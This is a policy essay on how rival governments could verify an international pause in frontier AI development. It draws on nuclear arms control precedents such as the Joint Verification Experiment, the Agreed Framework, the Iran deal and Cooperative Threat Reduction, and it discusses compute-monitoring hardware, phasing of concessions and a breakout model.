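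Suppose the two sides set the threshold at two kilograms of plutonium. A green light then means that the object contains more than two kilograms, but inspectors don't learn whether it contains 2.1 or 3.7. If they could change the threshold between tests, they could halve the range of possible masses each time. Ten yes-or-no answers would narrow a range of zero to eight kilograms to about eight grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold in advance.

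Both sides also have to trust the box. The host worries that it stores or transmits the full reading, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The host can keep the one that measured the warhead, so no stored reading leaves the country.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead, so none has been tested in a real dispute like the one over CargoScan.

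### Checking chips without seeing the work

An AI developer faces a similar problem, because the best evidence that a training run was permitted is the code, data and weights the developer wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Three of the layers rely on equipment. Security features inside the chips could log their activity for confidential analysis. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals while a separate, guarded set of chips re-ran some of the declared jobs. The rest rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

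Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed, so using several would provide a backup if one failed. They expect a determined state could probably get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

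The sensor layer depends on accounting for chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would take about 700,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of each month's hours, the missing 360,000 are too few for a forbidden run in one month but enough over two. If they can account for 99%, a cheat would need almost ten months. Inspectors don't have to see every job, but the unexplained hours have to stay small for as long as the agreement lasts.

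Inspectors can also limit what passes between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting 128 chips with fast links while allowing only a very slow connection to the outside. This would be enough for answering users' questions in text but not for training, in which chips constantly exchange large updates called gradients. For example, a model with a trillion weights has a gradient of about two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send over a link of one megabyte a second. If a cheat could compress the gradient a thousandfold, it would take 33 minutes. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site to enforce the limit, but would not need to see any code.

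*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes tapping every cable that leaves the data centre. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that works as a fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same one. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later demand the data behind any of them. The host would send that data to a protected facility that checks compliance without showing the inspectors the contents. The host could not substitute innocent data because its hash would not match. The design also tries to block messages hidden in the timing of the traffic. It would not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building, a gap it shares with exit monitoring under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

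The most ambitious equipment is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and produce claims about the chip's past or future behaviour that others could verify. In one version, an enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that rivals would probably need better security than existing commercial designs offer before they could trust it, because the makers of those designs plan for weaker attackers than governments and hurry to release new chips.

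Rivals could instead design the device together and justify each choice to one another. If they could not manage that, each could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each side could also make an enclosure, with one nested inside the other. Inspectors would also need to watch the factories and test samples of the finished devices. Testing one device in every thousand would give a 63% chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 10% chance if there were 100. Aarne and Petrie note that a cheat might need only one compromised device to take a powerful model out of the controlled system, and the sample would almost certainly miss it. Large stocks of older chips without the device would need separate monitoring.

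### What is ready

The equipment that reveals the least is the furthest from being ready to use. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, so they would often rely on physical access instead.

| Tool | What inspectors would learn | State of development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | number of chips, layout of the building | usable now | none, once the host agrees |
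| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | what staff tell them | usable now, with uncertain results | little preparation |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | almost everything | needs no new technology | none, once the host agrees |
| Slow links between groups of chips | how the chips are connected | needs minor changes to existing technology | no estimate |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | hashes and the results of later checks | a design | a few months for a small team to build a demonstration device |
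| FlexHEG | claims that the device confirms | a proposal | under two years to design and test one version |
| Confidential computing | the output of an agreed program | on sale, but not proven against states | more research, with no date |

The time for flexHEGs is Scher and Thiergart's rough estimate, and the time for fingerprints comes from the people who designed the method. Both cover building a device, not persuading two governments to trust it. Aarne and Petrie still described flexHEGs as a proposal in April 2025, so the two years would start only when a government began serious work. Nvidia already builds confidential computing into a commercial chip, the H100, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates it as needing research before governments could rely on it. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, and the paper cites earlier work reporting that confidential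 computing could not yet cover jobs spread across several, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Rivals could do some of the verification research together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification one of the more suitable subjects, but warn that joint work can expose sensitive information and give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor. They cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, but chip security is much more complicated.

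### Inspectors inside the laboratory

In the AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments do not have to wait for any of this equipment. They propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

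The proposal has practical advantages. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use existing systems. They could direct AI agents to search the records for suspicious work, then follow up on what the agents found. They could also enforce rules that inspectors could not enforce by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on AI research unsupervised or a ban on training models for particular skills. To find undeclared companies, the two governments would audit chip makers' sales and compare them with the chips at known sites. They would also check satellite images and electricity records.

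The obvious objection is that the inspectors would work for the rival the company is protecting its secrets from. A Chinese inspector who reads an American company's code and messages will learn how it trains its models, and an American inspector will learn the same in China. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets are leaking anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, companies share breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders or break into networks. If a country tried to race ahead in secret, its rival would soon catch up.

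This answer is only partly convincing. Companies do leak, but spies get fragments at some risk, and companies can improve their defences. Inspectors would have continuous legal access to most of what matters. Choussat and Khoja don't estimate how much rivals have already stolen, so it's hard to tell how much inspectors would add. If companies secured their models and methods, the argument would become weaker and inspections would put more at risk.

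If one country were ahead, it would also lose more than the other. Inspections that taught the follower the leader's methods would shorten the response window in Gan's model and make a breakout more tempting. The follower could promise not to use what it learned, but Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspectors suggests the leader would not believe the promise. During a long pause, stolen methods would be worth less because neither side could legally train with them, but they would regain their value as soon as the pause ended or either side broke it.

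The history of arms inspections supports narrower access than Choussat and Khoja propose. They also argue that if Russians and Americans could count warheads in each other's bases, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But the inspectors at Votkinsk never entered the plant, and later treaties let hosts cover the warheads while inspectors counted them. None of these inspectors read the designers' notes or correspondence.

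The equipment that would protect secrets is not ready, but two governments that were frightened enough might decide that losing some secrets was better than continuing to race. They could reduce the loss by borrowing from managed access, with inspectors who come from third countries, work only on the company's premises and keep away from the model weights. An AI system that both sides had examined could act as an information barrier for text by searching the records and showing the inspectors only the passages that might show a violation. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI of this kind depends on favourable advances in the technology. Until then, any document that a company withheld to protect a secret could also hide forbidden research.

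## Exchange access and concessions in stages

A host may accept what inspectors will see and still fear that it will open its data centres and get nothing in return. Its rival may fear that it will lift export controls and the host will then keep inspectors out. Phasing, in which each step depends on completion of the one before it, can reduce both risks.

### How much a small step proves

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, argued in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side in the Cold War should begin making concessions without waiting for a treaty. It would announce a modest concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other side to reciprocate. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Each concession had to be easy to check and small enough that the side making it could still defend itself. The first side could make bigger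 concessions if the other reciprocated, or stop with little lost if it didn't.

President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, traces a series of matching Soviet and American gestures over the following months. The limited test ban came within two months. Kennedy's announcement may have helped, though Khrushchev had other reasons for accepting a limited ban that summer.

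Dividing an exchange into small steps lowers the trust needed to start it, as a made-up example shows. Each side loses 6 by making its full concession and gains 10 from the other's. If both keep their word, each ends up 4 ahead, but a side that gives everything and receives nothing loses 6. A government should therefore accept a single exchange only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its rival is honest. If the two sides instead divide the exchange into ten equal steps and stop at the first failure, a rival that cheats at once inflicts a loss of only 0.6, so the exchange is worth starting if the chance of honesty is above about 13%.

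A dishonest rival could also match the first nine steps and then take the tenth without giving anything in return. If the steps were equal, the honest side would still end up 3 ahead, but if the last step contained half of the total value, it would end up 1 behind. Negotiators therefore have a reason not to leave the biggest exchange until the end.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) why small steps may reveal little about a rival. A state with bad intentions can make a small concession as easily as an honest state can, so both will make it. A concession is informative, or a "costly signal", only if an honest state would make it and a dishonest one would not. If the example had only two steps, a dishonest rival would prefer cheating on the first to behaving well and cheating on the second only if the first contained more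 than five-eighths of the total value. An honest government that took so large a first step would risk losing 3.75, and it would need to believe there was at least a 48% chance that its rival was honest.

Kydd's main case is Gorbachev. Under the 1987 missile treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 soldiers. Kydd argues that concessions of this size changed Western opinion of the Soviet Union because a government planning to attack would not have made them.

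The arithmetic also depends on a tenth of a concession being worth a tenth of the whole. This is roughly true of fuel oil or shipments of chips, but not of a model's weights, which a rival needs to copy only once. Access that could expose the weights doesn't become safer when negotiators divide it into ten visits.

### When a step counts as done

One side usually has to move first, because some steps take longer than others. A government can lift an export control in a day, but inspectors may need months to count another country's chips. The side that moves first takes the greater risk, so it helps if its step is easy to undo. The other side can also reduce that risk by signing its order in advance, to take effect when the first step is complete.

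Both sides then need to agree on what "complete" means. A promise to remove 5,000 chips from a named building by 1 March leaves less room for argument than a promise to reduce computing capacity. An outside body can decide whether the host has finished, as long as both sides trust it and it has enough access to check. If the rival decided, it could withhold approval to avoid giving what it promised in return, and if the host decided, the rival would have no reason to believe it.

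The two sides also need to consider what each would keep if the agreement ended. Suppose the United States lets China buy advanced chips and China admits American inspectors. Either side could end its concession in a day, but China would keep the chips it had bought and the United States would keep what its inspectors had learned. Two steps are a fair exchange if what each side would keep is about equally valuable, even if one concession looked much larger at first.

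### Measuring each other's bombs in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 3 July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The negotiators knew that seismographs could give only a rough estimate of an explosion's size. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, recalls that he and the other negotiators therefore arranged for each side to share the true sizes of some earlier tests and details of the rock, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the two governments would exchange these data only when they ratified the treaty, so the data were not available beforehand to reassure American senators, who doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough to ratify it.

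The uncertainty was real, but American officials exaggerated it. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), seismographs would put 95% of 150-kiloton explosions between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore be testing at 300 kilotons, but a 300-kiloton explosion had only about a one in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less. The rock under Nevada also absorbs more of the shock than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look too big. That formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. Washington corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested, and through the 1980s it accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

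Gorbachev first tried a step of the kind Osgood had recommended. The Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. President Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Reagan proposed instead that the two countries first fix the verification of the 1974 treaty and its companion on peaceful explosions, and then negotiate further limits on testing, and Gorbachev agreed.

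The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which the visiting team lowers a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Moscow preferred seismographs and objected that a hole so close to the bomb would help American spies. The two governments decided to try both methods before choosing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. On 9 December 1987 they agreed that each would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, and that the treaty would include the methods that proved accurate.

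In January 1988 each side's experts visited the other's site to plan the Joint Verification Experiment. In May the two governments signed the detailed procedures. According to a White House statement of 28 June (Reagan Library, 1988), the Soviet side insisted on holding the experiment before finishing the new terms for the treaty. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

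This was a well-designed first step because each side gave the other the same access within a month and could still reject the other's method. It also tested the question the negotiators disagreed on. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part, later said that the step-by-step work had built trust, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He had enjoyed the project, which may have influenced his view, but it did give weapons scientists from the two countries their first chance to work together.

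The result embarrassed the United States, which had proposed the method. CORRTEX put the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismographs had measured 140, as planned. The American government said the test had been within the limit, which was plausible because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%. If the Soviet government had treated the CORRTEX reading as proof, it could have accused the United States of the same violation that Washington had been alleging against Moscow.

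Both sides nevertheless accepted CORRTEX. Under the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), each could use it on any test with a planned size above 50 kilotons and carry out other on-site inspections above 35 kilotons. To guarantee some practice, the protocol also let each side measure two of the other's largest tests in any of the first five years in which the other held fewer than two above 50 kilotons, and one a year after that. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, but the Soviet Union never tested again. Ifft notes that Soviet teams monitored two American tests, while American teams monitored no Soviet ones.

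The sequence was slow. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Robert Barker, an American negotiator, expected the treaties to reach the Senate within six months if Moscow accepted CORRTEX. The Senate did not approve them until September 1990, two years after the experiment.

Moscow most wanted the final step, talks on limiting and ultimately ending tests. In a statement of 15 December 1988 (Reagan Library 1988), the White House promised to propose these talks immediately after ratification. When President Bush's administration sent the treaties to the Senate, it said that further limits would wait for an undefined period of implementation. Van der Vink and Paine believe that delay was the purpose all along. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside a bomb whose location the inspectors already know, so it was useless for finding secret tests under a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote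 Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban regarded this limitation as a virtue.

Both authors had an interest in seismology, since van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that had been running seismic stations near the Soviet test site since 1986. Gaffney's account is stronger evidence because it came from the other side of the argument. Whatever the motives, Washington controlled the last step, and the Soviet Union had no concession left to withhold when Washington postponed it.

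### Oil first, inspections later

The Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, had a similar problem with the order of steps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea had refused to let the agency's inspectors visit two waste sites that could have settled the matter. The Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production immediately but left the question of how much it had already separated until much later.

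| When | North Korea's part | Part of the United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | freeze its working reactor, two unfinished ones and its plutonium plant, with inspectors watching | none |
| Within three months | keep the freeze | begin deliveries of fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, and reduce trade barriers |
| After much of the work on two new reactors | accept full inspections, including of its past plutonium work | then deliver the key nuclear parts |
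| When the new reactors are complete (target 2003) | dismantle the old reactors and the plant | provide about 2,000 megawatts of capacity |

The new reactors were of a type less suited to making bomb material. The oil was to replace the energy North Korea gave up by freezing its old reactors.

There was a good argument for freezing North Korea's plants before settling how much plutonium it already had. About 8,000 fuel rods from the working reactor contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the unfinished reactors could have produced far more. Inspectors could monitor the freeze without knowing the size of the existing stock. If the United States had insisted on settling that first, North Korea might have gone on producing plutonium while the two sides argued.

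The drawback was that the most valuable steps on both sides came last. An international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan broke ground for the new reactors in August 1997 but did not pour the first concrete for them until August 2002, although they were meant to be finished in 2003. Members of Congress disliked paying for the oil, and shipments often arrived late. The IAEA expected its inspections of North Korea's past nuclear activities to take three or four years, and the Bush administration wanted them to begin. North Korea answered that its obligation was not yet due, because the Framework specified when it had to be in full compliance but not when the work had to start.

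The slow schedule also gave inspectors no way to check suspicions that arose in the meantime. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a tunnel at Kumchang-ri hid a nuclear plant. The Framework gave Washington no right to inspect the site, so it negotiated a visit separately, while also promising several hundred thousand tonnes of food aid. In May 1999 inspectors found the tunnel unfinished and empty.

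In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which the inspectors monitoring the frozen plants could not detect. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and restarted its reactor early in 2003, undoing an eight-year freeze in a few months. The freeze still prevented a lot of plutonium production, so the Framework had some value even as a temporary measure. But the two sides never came close to exchanging reactors for full inspections, and as the years passed each had more reason to doubt that the other would go through with it.

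### Relief on the day of proof

The negotiators of the Iran deal tied payments more closely to inspectors' findings. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) began with an interim agreement in November 2013, which took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and began to dilute or convert its stock of 20% uranium, which takes comparatively little further work to turn into bomb material. In return it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Two instalments of $450 million each depended on inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted first half and then all of the material it had promised to dilute. If Iran had stopped partway, it would have lost the remaining payments.

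The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. Iran had to do the physical work first, and completed it over the next six months. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, kept no more than 300 kilograms, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. In October, the United States and the European Union issued orders to lift sanctions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished. The agency confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day.

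The two sides' steps were not equally easy to undo. Iran could reinstall the centrifuges, because it kept them in storage under IAEA seal, but it would have needed much longer to replace the uranium or rebuild the reactor core. The other governments could restore sanctions but not recover the roughly $50 billion in usable assets that, by American estimates, Iran regained. In return, American officials estimated, the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

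The deal also set a time limit on disputes over undeclared sites. If inspectors asked for access and Iran did not satisfy them within 14 days, a commission of eight members had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a small site. Defenders answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That argument was good for enrichment but weaker for work on bomb design, which may need only computers and conventional explosives.

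Some definitions caused trouble. The agreement limited Iran's heavy water, which some reactors use, to 130 tonnes. The IAEA twice found Iran over the limit in 2016, by less than a tonne, and the other governments had to decide whether that mattered. The negotiators had also made sanctions relief depend on Iran completing a process about its past weapons research, rather than on its giving full answers. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out such research as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and sanctions relief went ahead.

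Iran's main complaint was that it received too little in return. Inspectors certified Iran's steps, but there was no similar check on whether the sanctions relief worked. Many European banks refused to handle Iranian business because they feared penalties under the remaining American sanctions, and by the spring of 2016 Iranian officials were saying that they had gained almost nothing. The six powers had removed the legal barriers as promised, but Iran had expected trade to follow. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

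### Why a slow start may fail with AI

Iran's first steps lengthened the other governments' response window, but a pause in AI development may shorten it. In Gan's example, the leader and the follower both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and the number of chips doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the chips only doubles its speed. After 24 months of the pause, a follower that cheated would have 16 times as many chips and could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. It would also catch up partly by learning from the leader's work, and more chips don't speed up that learning, so the time it needs to catch up would fall by about half rather than three-quarters.

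| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring floor (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for the floor | Chance of catching a breakout in time if monitoring stays at 0.0319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | 17% |

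The monitoring floor doubles in two years because inspectors have about half as long to find a violation. The ceiling stays at 0.0556 because the pause is worth no more than before. The floor reaches the ceiling at month 18.9, when inspectors have 6.9 months to find a violation. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing, which has a value of 1.0.

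Suppose negotiators copied the Agreed Framework and asked for little access at first. They count chips in the first year, add visits in the second and re-run training jobs in the third, and these stages produce 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 findings a month. These rates are made up, but they show how monitoring could improve every year and still never deter a breakout. The first rate is below the floor on the day the pause begins. The second is below it by month 12, when the floor is 0.0445, and the third is below it by month 24, as well as above the ceiling.

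Negotiators can avoid this by putting the stages before the pause. The "Plan A" scenario leaves six years between the agreement not to race and the pause. The two countries could use that time to count chips, practise visits and run an AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment, so that inspectors would already have the access they need when the pause begins.

They would also need to agree before the pause on later increases in monitoring. At the start, each country is 0.64 better off than it would be racing, so a host has a lot to lose by rejecting the schedule. By month 18 it is only 0.04 better off, so a host asked for more visits has little reason to accept. Starting at 0.0539 would deter a breakout for the first 18 months without any increase, but both countries would bear the burden of the extra monitoring from the first day, before they needed it.

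Cooperation would also end sooner if the honest country were slow to respond. If it needed a month to restart its own programme after a finding, cooperation would end at month 14.8, and if it needed two months, at month 10.9. A procedure for settling disputes would have the same effect if it delayed the finding. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days, which is most of a month.

Other terms would make the agreement last longer. If both countries do the same verified safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause is so close to its end that the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. The countries could also limit the growth in chips. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because computing capacity grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it shrinking. Inspectors could verify the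 freeze by counting chips, but the freeze would also hold back ordinary commercial uses of AI.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. The dates depend on the illustrative payoffs and on the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If chips doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If learning from the leader supplied 61% of the follower's early progress instead of 81%, cooperation would end at month 8. If the follower relied only on its own research, no agreement could start. Gan also fixed the leader's window at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and a leader that cheats wins after making 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

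Gan's definition of a successful breakout matters even more. The follower wins if it passes the leader's halted models, even briefly. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. If only that final level matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the deadline no longer applies to it. The deadline is more plausible if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack.

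The model also leaves out what each side learns about the other, which Osgood and Kydd expected to be the main benefit of steps. A government that had watched its rival keep its promises for a year might believe that the rival preferred the pause, and accept less monitoring instead of asking for more. But learning takes time. The Joint Verification Experiment and the treaty terms that followed took 36 months from the first agreement to entry into force, almost twice as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

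## Pay for access: Cooperative Threat Reduction in the former Soviet Union

Phasing works best when each side has something comparable to give at each step. When one side has far more to open or destroy than the other, or cannot afford to do what it has promised, its rival sometimes pays. The United States paid North Korea in fuel oil to freeze its reactors, and had already begun paying for much more work in the former Soviet Union.

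Congress started that programme in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow. The Soviet Union was falling apart, with more than 11,000 long-range nuclear warheads spread over Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that someone would seize, steal or sell some of them. Their amendment let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help transport, guard and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR).

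### What Congress paid for

*Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf 2001), a briefing for Congress, gives the sums Congress approved for the Pentagon's part of the work.

| Fiscal year | Approved, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 400 a year |
| 1996 | 300 |
| 1997 | 365 |
| 1998 | 382 |
| 1999 | 440 |
| 2000 | 476 |
| 2001 | about 440 |

The government spent this money slowly. It spent less than $30 million in the first year and about a tenth of the available $1.2 billion in the first three years, and its authority to spend $329 million expired. The first Bush administration had thought the programme premature. Diplomats also had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" with each recipient, covering customs rules and the legal protection of American staff, and then a separate agreement for each project.

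By early 2001 the Pentagon had told Congress it planned to spend $3.1 billion on the program, and it had spent about $2 billion. Just over half of the planned money was for destroying weapons and their launchers. Almost a third was for protecting warheads and nuclear material, for instance with bulletproof blankets, secure containers and better railway wagons. Most of the rest was for converting arms factories to civilian production and giving weapons scientists peaceful work.

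The Pentagon hired American firms to provide equipment and services rather than simply giving Russia cash. This made the aid harder to divert, and it meant that much of it could not arrive unless Russia let Americans onto the site.

Other departments ran their own programmes. The Energy Department received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 to protect nuclear material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

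### What the money destroyed

By January 2014 the programme had helped to deactivate 7,616 warheads and eliminate 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. The Congressional Research Service estimates that Congress provided $1.8 billion for eliminating long-range weapons in Russia, $594 million in Ukraine, $65 million in Kazakhstan and $3 million in Belarus. The total, about $2.4 billion over two decades, is less than a third of the $8 billion a year that the Pentagon said it spent on running America's long-range nuclear forces in the mid-1990s.

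The case for payment is strongest outside Russia. In 1994 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory, and American promises of aid helped to persuade them. The Clinton administration said that persuading them also required paying to house discharged officers and clean up old bases, and Congress allowed both. From 1996 Congress stopped allowing this, because many members wanted the money spent only on dealing with the weapons themselves.

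The effect of the money is harder to judge in Russia, which had already agreed to reduce its forces under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The aid may mainly have made the reductions faster and safer. Some members of Congress thought that officials exaggerated the results and that America was subsidising the Russian armed forces. Donald Rumsfeld, before he became defence secretary in 2001, said that Russia should not ask for more money to dismantle weapons while it was building new ones. But whatever Russia did with the money it saved, American contractors had destroyed missiles that could have been used against the United States.

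The United States could count destroyed silos and submarines, but the results of training guards or building trust with laboratories are much harder to measure. Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review how the Pentagon measured the program's success. In 2012 the academy advised officials to set clear, measurable objectives and explain how these served American security before trying to measure anything.

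The warhead figure also needs care, because removing a warhead from a missile does not destroy it. Russia dismantled its warheads in its own plants, and American officials hoped that the store they were helping to build for the plutonium would provide evidence of the dismantling.

### The rights that came with the money

The United States insisted on enough access to confirm that Russia had installed the equipment correctly and was using it for its intended purpose. Pentagon contracting rules required recipients to allow such checks. By 1995 Congress had also ordered the administration to submit audit and accounting reports on the aid and to report on whether recipients were keeping their arms control agreements.

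In 2002 the G8 countries adopted similar terms when they promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. Recipients had to accept "effective monitoring, auditing, and transparency measures" and let donors visit work sites.

These rights were narrower than those of arms inspectors. They covered only what the United States had funded, so an American official could check that a crane supplied under the program was being used to dismantle missiles but could not ask to see a factory that had received no aid. They were also one-sided, since Russia paid for nothing in the United States and so had nothing to audit there.

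Congress also tried to use the aid as leverage by requiring the president to certify that recipients met certain conditions. Presidents could waive some of these conditions so that work continued, and the Congressional Research Service (2009) lists the waivers among the programme's long-running disputes. Woolf sets out the argument against tying aid to Russia's wider behaviour, which is that Russia might give up the money, keep its weapons and continue the policies that Congress disliked. The United States wanted the weapons destroyed for its own sake, so its threat to stop paying was not very believable.

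### The plutonium store at Mayak

In the early 1990s, Russian officials said that a shortage of secure storage for nuclear material might stop them from dismantling warheads. American agencies could not confirm that there was a shortage. The Pentagon still agreed in 1992 to help design a storage facility at the Mayak nuclear complex, and in 1993 to help build it.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by the congressional audit office, describes how the American share of the cost grew. In 1996 the Pentagon promised to pay no more than half of the cost, or about $275 million, for two buildings that would hold 50,000 containers. Russia then failed to pay its half. By 1999 the Pentagon expected to spend $413 million, about 90% of the total, on one building that would hold 25,000 containers. This tripled the American cost per container, from $5,500 to about $16,500. Russian officials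 also asked for a garage, a car wash and a bus station, but the Pentagon refused.

Russia could shift the cost in this way because the Pentagon wanted the store and had already paid for part of it. In January 1999 Russia agreed to cap the American contribution at $413 million, but that sum covered half of the store as originally planned.

The more serious dispute was about what inspectors could learn. The United States wanted to confirm three things:

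- that Russia was storing the plutonium safely,
- that Russia would not use it in weapons again, and
- that it had come from dismantled warheads.

Negotiators made progress on the first two. Russia was also willing to let Americans measure whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and to promise in writing that it had come from warheads. But the Soviet Union may have produced as much as 200 tonnes of plutonium, and some of it may never have been in a warhead. Russia could therefore have filled the store with weapons-grade plutonium while leaving its warheads intact.

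American officials wanted to measure the shape of the plutonium pieces, which would have been better evidence. Russian officials answered that they would reshape every piece before sending it to Mayak. When the Americans asked to take measurements at the plant that did the reshaping, Russia refused because the measurements might reveal secrets and because the United States was not paying for any work at that plant.

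The Pentagon responded by offering to help pay for preparing, packaging and transporting the plutonium if Russia gave Americans access to the plants involved. This would have cost about $223 million for 50 tonnes, more than half the cost of building the store. GAO reported that the two sides had not agreed on these terms by April 1999. Money might have resolved Russia's second objection, but the first would have remained unless the two sides also found a way to measure the plutonium without revealing its design.

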